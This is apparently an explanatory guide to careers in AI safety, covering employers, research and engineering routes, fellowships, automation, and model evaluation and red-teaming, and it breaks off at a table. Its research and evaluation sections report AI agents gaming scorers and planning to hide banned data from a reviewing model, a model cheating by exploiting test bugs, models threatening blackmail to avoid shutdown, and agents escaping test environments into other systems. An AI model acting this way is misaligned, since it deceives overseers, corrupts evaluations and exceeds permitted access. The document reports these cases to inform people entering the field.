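# Careers in AI Safety: Research, Engineering, Policy and Operations

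## The field, its employers and its kinds of job

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical means or through policy and institutions. The people who do it include researchers, engineers, security specialists, civil servants, lawyers, operations staff, campaigners and journalists. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide according to the most recent field-wide count, from September 2025.

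### What the work aims to prevent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI's dangers, with contributions from over 100 experts. It groups the risks into three categories, which IISD summarises in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability to loss of human control over AI systems. Systemic risks are wider social effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. People in AI safety mostly focus on the extreme cases, above all catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

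Holden Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, explains how people could lose control of AI. Developers train AI largely by trial and error, rewarding the outputs they judge to be good. When they are mistaken, they reward wrong answers, and so may unintentionally train a system to deceive them. Such a system could end up pursuing goals that nobody chose. If companies then used large numbers of these systems throughout the economy, people might be unable to take back control. Tests offer limited reassurance, because a system that only appears to behave well can look the same to the tester as one that does.

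People disagree about how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, guessed in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10%, and noted that some experts would say 0.5% and others more than 50%. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI harms are for the vast majority of risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Some AI ethics researchers reject the emphasis on catastrophe because they think it distracts regulators, academics and funders from harms that AI already causes, and that it helps the companies causing those harms to recruit staff. The complaint about recruitment matters for careers because those companies employ many of the people in the field.

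People outside the field use "AI safety" more loosely. LinkedIn reported in September 2026 that AI safety vacancies had grown 91% in a year, but Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) describes the typical work as checking whether a chatbot reveals confidential information or produces unsuitable content. Much of that is ordinary product testing, so its growth is weak evidence of growth in jobs aimed at preventing severe harm.

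### Technical work, governance work and support

Technical work changes AI systems or measures them. It includes alignment research, which tries to build systems whose aims match what people intend, and security work to stop thieves from copying a powerful model. Governance work concerns the rules about what a company must do before it releases a model, who checks, and what happens if the company fails the check. Support work makes both possible, and includes running organisations, training newcomers and giving out money.

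A single policy can need policy, technical and operations staff. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill, released by two members of the US Congress in June 2026, that would make frontier developers hire licensed outside auditors. Legislative staff have to draft and negotiate that requirement. Someone with a technical background has to work out what an auditor could test. This is a job in technical AI governance, the technical work that makes rules for AI possible to write, check or enforce. If the bill passed, the auditing firms would need managers who could recruit, contract and keep the accounts.

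### Who employs them, and who pays

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose models. Investors, customers and, in DeepMind's case, a parent company pay the salaries. Most jobs at these companies support the product, so 80,000 Hours lists only their safety, policy and security roles on its job board. Resources for safety work depend on the company's other plans. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, but it dissolved the team within a year.

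Among the nonprofits, Redwood Research does technical research, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests models, GovAI advises decision-makers, and MATS pairs new researchers with mentors. They are funded mostly by donations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published material on hiring, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. The foundation won't fund some entire categories of projects, so job seekers who want to work on those will find few nonprofits able to pay them.

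University work usually happens in a professor's research group, often of three to twenty people, or in a centre such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The university pays its permanent staff. Government and foundation grants typically cover much of the rest, including the pay of many doctoral students and short-term researchers.

Governments are the newest of the large employers. Britain has its AI Security Institute, the European Commission its AI Office and the United States its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund them, so their size depends on politics. The same draft US bill would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre, but the bill's prospects in Congress were poor from the start. A few private firms fall outside these categories, including start-ups that sell tools for security or interpretability (the study of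 what happens inside a model).

### The job families

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* sorts AI-focused career paths under nine headings, some by subject (AI hardware, China) and some by activity (advocacy, grantmaking). The table below groups jobs by activity, because that determines how people spend their working day.

| Job family | What a day's work produces | Usual employers |
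|---|---|---|
| Technical research | An experimental result or a proof, and a written account of it | Companies, nonprofits, universities |
| Research engineering | Working code, training runs and tools for experiments | Companies, nonprofits, government institutes |
| Research management | Project plans, feedback on drafts, decisions about what to drop | Nonprofits, companies |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Tests, scored model runs and reports of failures | Companies, nonprofits, government institutes |
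| AI security | Threat assessments, access controls, fixes for weaknesses | Companies, governments |
| Government and legislative work | Briefings, draft rules, advice to ministers or members | Governments, parliaments |
| Think-tank research, technical governance and law | Policy papers, proposed standards, legal analysis | Nonprofits, universities |
| Company policy, trust and safety | Rules for using a product, decisions on abuse, launch reviews | Companies |
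| Operations | Contracts, payroll, hiring rounds, events | All employers |
| Fieldbuilding | Courses, fellowships, introductions between candidates and employers | Nonprofits |
| Grantmaking | Assessments of proposals, recommendations to fund or decline | Foundations |
| Founding and leadership | Strategy, budgets, senior hires, funding bids | Nonprofits, start-ups |
| Advocacy, communications and journalism | Campaigns, meetings with legislators, articles and films | Nonprofits, media |

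One person may belong to two of these job families. In an organisation of five people, for example, the operations lead often runs the fellowship as well. Zurek separates operations from fieldbuilding by the judgement involved. An operations manager makes sure that salaries are paid, whereas a fieldbuilder has to know the field well enough to decide which kinds of people it will need next.

### Research scientist, research engineer, research manager

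Applicants confuse the titles research scientist, research engineer and research manager more than any others, and employers do little to clarify them. A research scientist mainly chooses and answers research questions. A research engineer mainly builds and runs the experiments and software that research needs. A research manager plans and supports other people's research without necessarily leading its content.

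Research and engineering jobs overlap in current advertisements. Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, a Korean newspaper report of October 2026, describes an Anthropic advertisement that covers alignment research engineers and scientists together. The person hired develops ways to supervise models that exceed human ability in some domain, and checks models for worrying behaviour before release. In one sample project, the team trains a model to defeat a safety technique and then measures how well the existing defences hold.

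That project illustrates how a team might divide the work. The scientist would decide which technique to attack and what would count as the defence failing. The engineer would set up the training, run it a few hundred times, and find that a third of the apparent failures came from a bug in the scoring. In a small team, either might do the other's part. The manager would get the team more computing time, ask in the second week whether the result could change anybody's mind, and notice that the youngest member had been stuck for days.

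Zurek stresses that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. Zurek also lists research managers among the hardest senior people to find, because the field has trained many juniors but has few people to supervise them.

### From a few theorists to a labour market

The first AI safety organisations employed people to think about AI systems that did not yet exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Together they had a small number of posts, mostly for people inclined towards mathematics or philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now concentrates on policy and communications.

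AI companies brought demand for engineers. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. The archive of 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* reflects the change, going from a reading syllabus in August 2016 to a guide to entering the field as a machine-learning engineer, by Catherine Olsson and the 80,000 Hours team, in November 2018. In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused rival. MATS also began that year.

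Governments entered the field in 2023. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and set up its own institute, which by 2025 had an estimated 75 people on safety work, several times the staff of the early theory groups. Training has since grown faster than any other part of the field. Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the latest count of people working in the field.

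### How many people work in it

Zurek collected the available material in late April 2026, found no high-quality headcount newer than 2023, and asked for someone to make one. The 2023 estimate, from Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* for 80,000 Hours, is about 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

Hilton's often-repeated estimate of 400 workers, three quarters of them technical, came from an exercise that took about two days. Hilton made three estimates for technical work (196, 580 and 267) and three for governance and strategy (151, 100 and 81), all in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. Hilton then took the geometric mean of each set (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together), which is less affected by a single high estimate than an ordinary average. This gives roughly 310 technical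 and 107 governance workers, or about 420 in all, consistent with the published figure. Hilton left out people still training and anyone whose work only indirectly reduces existential risk. A separate guess for complementary roles came to about 800, but its interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so it is almost uninformative.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a forum post that compared earlier guesses of 100 to 300 people, has a successor from September 2025, which predates Zurek's review. The newer count, made organisation by organisation, lists 620 people in technical work and 489 in non-technical work. These figures are rough and mostly estimated from organisations' websites. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A reader at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, where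 the list had 10, and a reader at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The count largely omits Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that.

The number of staff at the companies is the biggest uncertainty in the total. The 2025 list counts about 105 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public pages for a Bloomberg Opinion column of March 2026 and found 373 at those three and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, as the column is titled in Mint, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called the estimate too low and declined to give their own. Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows, people in bug-bounty schemes and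 staff who work on chatbots' effects on mental health. Replacing the 105 with 373 would raise the total to nearly 1,400, though the two figures use different definitions.

So 1,100 is the best figure with a date attached, and the true number for late 2026 is probably higher. Another claim, of "a few thousand", should carry little weight. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale*, where a language model checked the claim against its source, traces it to a wider definition that covers all major AI risks.

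### Who produces the evidence

Much of what an outsider can learn about these careers comes from organizations that recruit for them. 80,000 Hours writes guides, runs a job board and produced the 2023 headcount. MATS publishes figures on its own graduates and interviews with hiring managers. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving write about the shortage of grantmakers. Zurek admits that the review relies on those grantmakers for its section on grantmaking and on MATS for nearly everything else, and several of these insiders commented on the draft. Coefficient Giving has also funded both 80,000 Hours and MATS.

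The bias this could cause would mostly encourage people to enter the field. An organisation that trains people has reason to report that employers are short of trained people and that its graduates do well. MATS, for example, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but Zurek warns that MATS is unusually prestigious and that other programmes may well place fewer. People who applied for two years and gave up seldom publish their experiences. Even the headcount can be used for recruitment, because Hilton concludes from it that the problem is "highly neglected", which is one of the reasons 80,000 Hours gives for working on it. However, Hilton published the workings and a very wide interval, and recruiters see more applicants than anyone else.

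A shared funder could distort the record in a less obvious way. People who depend on one foundation have little to gain from writing that its priorities are wrong, and projects outside its interests employ fewer people who might describe them. Technical research also has by far the most coverage, while Zurek found almost nothing public and current on what policy organisations want from applicants. LinkedIn and Glass.ai are outside this group, but they count a much broader set of jobs, so their figures cannot confirm or correct the insiders' figures.

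## Technical research and research engineering

Technical AI safety research ranges from experiments on current models to mathematical work on the properties a safe system would need. In its career review of the field, 80,000 Hours finds fewer jobs in the mathematical work and thinks most of the supporting roles in that area are in universities. The experimental jobs involve a lot of programming.

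### One project from question to result

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do a piece of alignment research on their own. The agents had to retrain small language models to reduce faults such as deception, without making the models worse at other things. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, Wen is at UC Berkeley and Kirchner is at Anthropic. The split below between scientist, engineer and manager is based on the usual job descriptions, not on who did what in this study.

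A scientist first turns the question into one that an experiment can answer. Chen and colleagues picked ten faults that already had public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks per fault. The team held back another benchmark to check whether improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen.

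The scientist also has to define improvement. For each benchmark the team calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The team then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. Suppose that a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and nothing on another. The ordinary average would be 45%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

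An engineer builds the system that runs all this. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Much of the engineering was meant to prevent cheating. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-back test data, another AI model read the code for each method before it could run, and the scoring program rejected any code that had changed since approval. The scoring program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

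The team also wanted a human comparison, which created the sort of work a research manager does. It recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, at $150 an hour, or about $34,000 in total if they all used the full time. Somebody had to find these people, agree terms and keep the rest of the project moving while their ideas came in. A good manager would also have asked whether the comparison was worth the money, given that the humans got one attempt each and the agents tried about 150 methods.

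The best methods beat the original model on the held-back benchmark for all ten faults, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one. The scientist then has to judge how far to trust these results. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison with human ideas as a direct contest, partly because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and partly because the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. They released their code and benchmarks so that other teams can check the work.

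### What employers ask for

Some job advertisements, such as Anthropic's, cover both scientists and engineers. It then helps to ask whether the job is to lead or to contribute. 80,000 Hours uses "leads" for people who propose projects and set direction, and "contributors" for people who carry the projects out. Contributors need to be very good programmers, while leads program less but need more theory and more "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance.

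MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It also found that frontier companies separate research from implementation. A researcher might find that a technique reduces harmful answers, and an implementation engineer then has to put it into the product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill most implementation jobs with engineers they already employ, because outsiders cannot practise on their systems.

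MATS looks first for research managers who enjoy helping others, but it also requires a technical background. Managers need enough research experience to give useful feedback, and often have an advanced degree in a subject like computer science or physics. They also need to break projects into tasks and follow up on them. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, did a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career, and found that what he had enjoyed was talking to researchers about their work. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger had worked on nuclear fusion and taught physics. Avery Griffin, a former research manager, had to find out in a half-hour conversation how someone was doing, including what they weren't saying.

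Some companies now let applicants use AI in coding interviews because staff use it all the time at work, according to Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS (interview in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast, January 2026).

### Three ways in

**A doctorate** takes four to six years, and getting a place can take another year or two. Good machine-learning programmes are competitive, so applicants usually need publications and references from academics, and some people work first as research assistants to get them. Finishing a doctorate shows employers that a candidate can choose a question and pursue it for years. Many applicants never get a place, and some students leave because the work is isolating or their supervisor is poor, which is hard to judge in advance.

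A doctorate makes the most sense for people who want to lead research. 80,000 Hours calls it practically the default route to that job, since students practise running their own research agenda. They can do useful safety research during the degree. Kidd also advises many people to stay in academia, because MATS fellows who arrive with research experience do much better than those with less.

Most of the jobs, however, don't require a doctorate. Only about 15% of MATS fellows already have one, and a contributor can be promoted to lead, particularly at large companies where the two roles overlap. Someone who mainly wants to build experiments will usually learn faster in an engineering job. The most important work may also be over before the student graduates. 80,000 Hours replies that a person's fit with a particular doctorate matters more than the delay, and that students can leave if AI advances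 faster than they expected. This is a fair reply for someone with a good supervisor and a relevant topic, but a weak one for someone who would be accepting their only offer.

**Engineering** is usually the quickest route for people who can already program well. They learn the basics of deep learning, take a software job at a large technology company or a promising start-up, move into machine learning, and then apply to a safety team. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people switch from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years. Software experience shows that a candidate can navigate a large codebase and coordinate with the people who share it, which employers told MATS was a common gap, but it doesn't show that they can design an experiment. Kidd says that many people do a moderate amount of retraining and then can't find a job.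 Engineers who first join a frontier company in another role may have an easier time because many of its implementation jobs go to existing staff, though they would be helping to build its products in the meantime.

In **self-study followed by a fellowship**, the applicant first takes an introductory course in AI safety, learns some machine learning and writes up a small piece of research for others to read. The applicant then spends a few months with a mentor and leaves with a paper and a reference. MATS (2026) advertises a 12-week programme starting in January 2027, with $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects. MATS reports that 75 of the 98 fellows in a 2025 cohort went on to a six-month extension.

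Most people on this route do not get a fellowship. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to score applicants for experimental research, giving 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. It then cut the research skills score by 40% for applicants whose experience was far from the projects on offer. A strong researcher from another field could therefore lose up to 20 points out of 100 before a mentor read the application. Some mentors also set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asks applicants to spend about ten hours on a small investigation and present their findings, and he allows them to use AI tools.

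Fellows can still fail to find a job afterwards. Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can do good research without close supervision.

### What happened to MATS fellows

In a 2025 announcement, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. The announcement included no response rate or definition of working on AI safety. In a later one, MATS counted founders of "organizations or research teams", a looser category than active start-ups. Several alumni can also co-found the same organisation, so there may be fewer than one new organisation for every ten alumni.

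An alumni survey from 2024 has a clearer method and a similar result. Richards reports that 72 people, or 46% of alumni from the first four programmes, answered it. Of these, 78% said they worked on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research that may or may not have been paid. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did such work, to 90%, if all of them did. People who had left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the true figure was more likely below 78% than above it.

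MATS reports that 61% of the fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Another 33% were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a doctorate. A further 17% hadn't found employment by that December. The fellows had little time to look for work, so the figures are a poor guide to where they ended up, but they do suggest that a fellowship often leads to another temporary position first.

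A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, but MATS warns that they were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The table in MATS's analysis shows at least 83% of respondents in every cohort at AI safety organisations, whereas the summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. When asked how MATS had helped, respondents most often cited better skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

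Even a perfect survey wouldn't show how many of these people entered the field because of MATS. The program chooses applicants who already have research to show, and many of them would have found another way in. A better test would compare the last people to receive offers with the first people on the waiting list. MATS has the data to try this, because its mentors rank their applicants.

### Why juniors struggle to get hired

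AI safety organisations have few senior researchers, and each can supervise only so many people well. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one on Anthropic's alignment science team had as many as 18. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take almost half of a 40-hour week, and the manager also needs time to read drafts and do research.

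Employers therefore ask whether a new person's work will be worth the time spent supervising them. The work of a capable junior who needs three hours of help a week may not be, even when there is money for the salary. Hiring managers tell Kidd that they have the money and the need, but can't find people who meet their standard. Fellowships can be just as cautious. Zurek found in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many accept fewer people than they have room for.

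Employers also put so much weight on references because they fear making a serious hiring mistake. They can learn little from a CV or an interview about how much help somebody will need, but a trusted colleague who has worked with that person for three months knows. Professors' letters are less useful because, as one interviewee told MATS, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Juniors need supervised experience to become independent, but employers want independence before they will supervise anyone. Independence doesn't strictly depend on age or degrees. The median MATS fellow is 27, and about 20% of fellows have no bachelor's degree.

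Research managers could relieve some of the pressure. MATS fellows estimate on average that they get 18% more done because of their manager, and Filan notes that a manager with six fellows would then add roughly the output of one more fellow (6 × 18% = 108%). The fellows' estimates are self-reported, and Filan calls the numbers plausible but not obvious. Managers are scarce because the job needs someone who is good with people and has research experience, a combination Kidd describes as hard to hire for. The shortage is worst in organisations that have outgrown informal management. When yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed employers for MATS in 2024, technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted people who could manage and support research even more than they wanted researchers.

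Internal approval can limit hiring too, not just supervision. Some large organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but couldn't get the posts approved, and more research managers wouldn't help with that.

### What automation does to these jobs

The agents in Chen and colleagues' project read the literature, tried a method, checked the score and tried again, which is work a junior researcher might otherwise do. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, so running five of them for that long would have cost about $130, excluding the processors. This is less than the team paid a human researcher for one hour. Agents that started from a researcher's idea got similar results to those that didn't, over 30 runs of each kind.

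In a separate early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version of Opus 4.8 scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so these scores don't show that the unfinished version was nearly as safe overall.

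The humans still chose the faults, validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules against cheating. The rules were necessary, as the team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents planned to hide banned training data from the AI model that reviewed their code.

Anthropic's figures suggest that automation is spreading quickly. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which humans still supervised. The figure covers research and development in general, so the share for safety research could be quite different.

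Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents were much less successful when they had no score to improve. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then assessed the results as they would a conference submission.

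The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems.

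Two papers are a small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which may do better. Still, their results fit with those of Chen and colleagues. Agents can now do the engineering in both kinds of project and can find good methods when they can measure their progress on a benchmark, but they are much worse at deciding what evidence would answer a question.

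A lot of alignment research has no reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research of this sort could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. If this is right, automation will increase the need for people who can find mistakes in research that looks finished, which beginners are seldom good at.

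The employers MATS interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They already find that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. A majority of the technical organisations expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, while Kidd expects managers to be the most sought after. He is also more optimistic than the employers about young people, who have often used the latest tools more than their seniors have. These forecasts have little track record. When a reader asked how well the 2024 interviews had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

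If the employers are right, the field has a further problem, because researchers have usually developed taste by running other people's experiments and seeing which ones fail. If agents take over that work, organisations will have to train people in some other way or run even shorter of supervisors. For now, a beginner whose main project raises a benchmark score is competing with an agent that costs $4 an hour. A project that shows why the benchmark is misleading would be better evidence of the judgement employers say they can't find.

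## Evaluating models and red-teaming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some tests measure a dangerous skill, such as hacking. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures. A developer that finds its model is very capable in biology may make it refuse certain requests from the public. If the model behaves badly, the developer may postpone the release.

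### How METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and published a summary on 26 June. METR did not list who did each part, but its job advertisements show which specialists it hires for this kind of work.

Senior researchers choose which risk to evaluate. METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, which might lead to people losing control of AI. METR mostly tested what the model could do rather than how it tended to behave, because it thinks the limited abilities of current models are the more important barrier to a catastrophe. It also judged whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

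Task developers write the tests. METR used its standard set of software tasks, an earlier version of which appears in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Each task has instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the answer. One task, which takes people about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run up to 30 times faster.

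METR's *Task Development Engineer* advertisement covers checking old tasks as well as writing new ones. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version of the test used on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It usually changed or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could get a good score without solving the problem.

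Software engineers build the platform that runs the tests. In *METR is hiring*, an older recruitment post, METR asked applicants to picture 100 containers (separate software environments) where AI agents work on different tasks at once. The platform can affect a model's score. METR recently switched to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and found that two of the five models it compared had done significantly better on the old platform.

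People then attempt the same tasks so that evaluators can express the model's ability in human terms. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* advertisement offered $100 an hour plus bonuses for such work, and at the basic rate those hours would cost about $250,000. The times depend heavily on who does the tasks. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Because long tasks are expensive to time, METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates the rest.

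An engineer typically runs the model eight times on each task, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A full run is therefore about 1,800 attempts, each marked pass or fail. Someone with statistical training then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

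GPT-5.6 Sol made this calculation very difficult because it often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
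|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it decided that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It still had to give OpenAI and the public a usable answer, so it turned to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical threshold. This expert judgement may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI, which supplied the other benchmark scores.

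METR told applicants in its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertisement that the time-horizon test was close to saturation, meaning that models would soon pass nearly all of it. METR is working on a replacement and expects to start using it within 6 to 18 months. People who do this work can expect to rebuild their tests regularly.

### How red-teaming differs

An evaluator has to give each model the same tasks so that the scores are comparable. A red-teamer tries to make a system fail or misbehave so that somebody can fix the weakness, and changes tactics after every attempt. A single success is a useful finding. Failing to find a weakness is harder to interpret, because a more skilled attacker might have found one.

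METR does both model evaluation and red-teaming. According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new vulnerabilities and gave the companies a list of problems to fix, whereas the GPT-5.6 Sol test gave OpenAI an estimate of the model's ability.

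Red-teaming can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but people sometimes mistake the result for a measurement of how often the behaviour occurs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was planning to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers set out to produce this behaviour and repeatedly adjusted the scenario to get it. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to teach people about the risks. The experiment showed that blackmail was possible, but not how often a model would try it in ordinary use. That year the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions.

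### The backgrounds employers want

Software engineers have the widest choice of jobs. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. Even on its chemical and biological team and its human influence team, the open jobs were for people who could build the tests: a senior software engineer on the first and an engineering lead on the second. Some employers want a lot of experience. METR asked for at least seven years in its *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement.

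Biologists and chemists decide what would count as dangerous help from a model and judge whether its answers would work in practice. They often work for specialist organisations. *SecureBio*, an online summary of that nonprofit's work for Anthropic, lists multiple-choice virology questions and longer tasks that the nonprofit developed with Deloitte and Signature Science. Security testers do similar work for hacking, where they can check whether an attack succeeded. The Institute recruits for a team on cyber and autonomous systems and for an alignment red team.

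Social scientists know how to run experiments on people, which evaluators need to do when they study whether AI can change someone's beliefs. Behavioural scientists are also used to the problem the Institute complained about, because they routinely ask what a subject would have done without the experimenter's prompting. Statisticians help decide how many attempts a test needs and how much confidence to place in the result, which gets harder as the systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that moving from single models to groups of interacting agents adds many new sources of variation.

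### Staff, contractors and bounty hunters

Salaried evaluators help choose which risks to evaluate, see confidential information and are responsible for the conclusions. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement, which covers most of its research jobs, listed pay of $286,000 to $503,000. METR restricts what staff can discuss, even with colleagues. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR.

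Short-term contractors do a defined piece of the work, such as attempting tasks so that METR can measure how long people take. METR asked these contractors for at least 16 hours and chose them by their performance on a sample task, so they didn't need formal credentials. Bounty work is even less secure, because the organisation pays only for submissions it accepts. In 2023 METR offered bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and working tasks. Contracts and bounties let people find out whether the work suits them without a long commitment, and a good task is something to show an employer. This kind of work gives little practice at deciding what results mean, which METR found the hardest part of evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

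Incidents in 2026 made containment a larger part of the job. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. METR's *Security Engineer* advertisement now includes isolating agents during tests and controlling what they can access, and it lists the agents themselves as a source of pressure on METR's security. The AI Security Institute is recruiting technical staff to work on controls for agents and on forensics. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in August, which shows that a contractor who runs one kind of test for one client can lose the work suddenly.

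### Who employs evaluators

| Employer | Access to models | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
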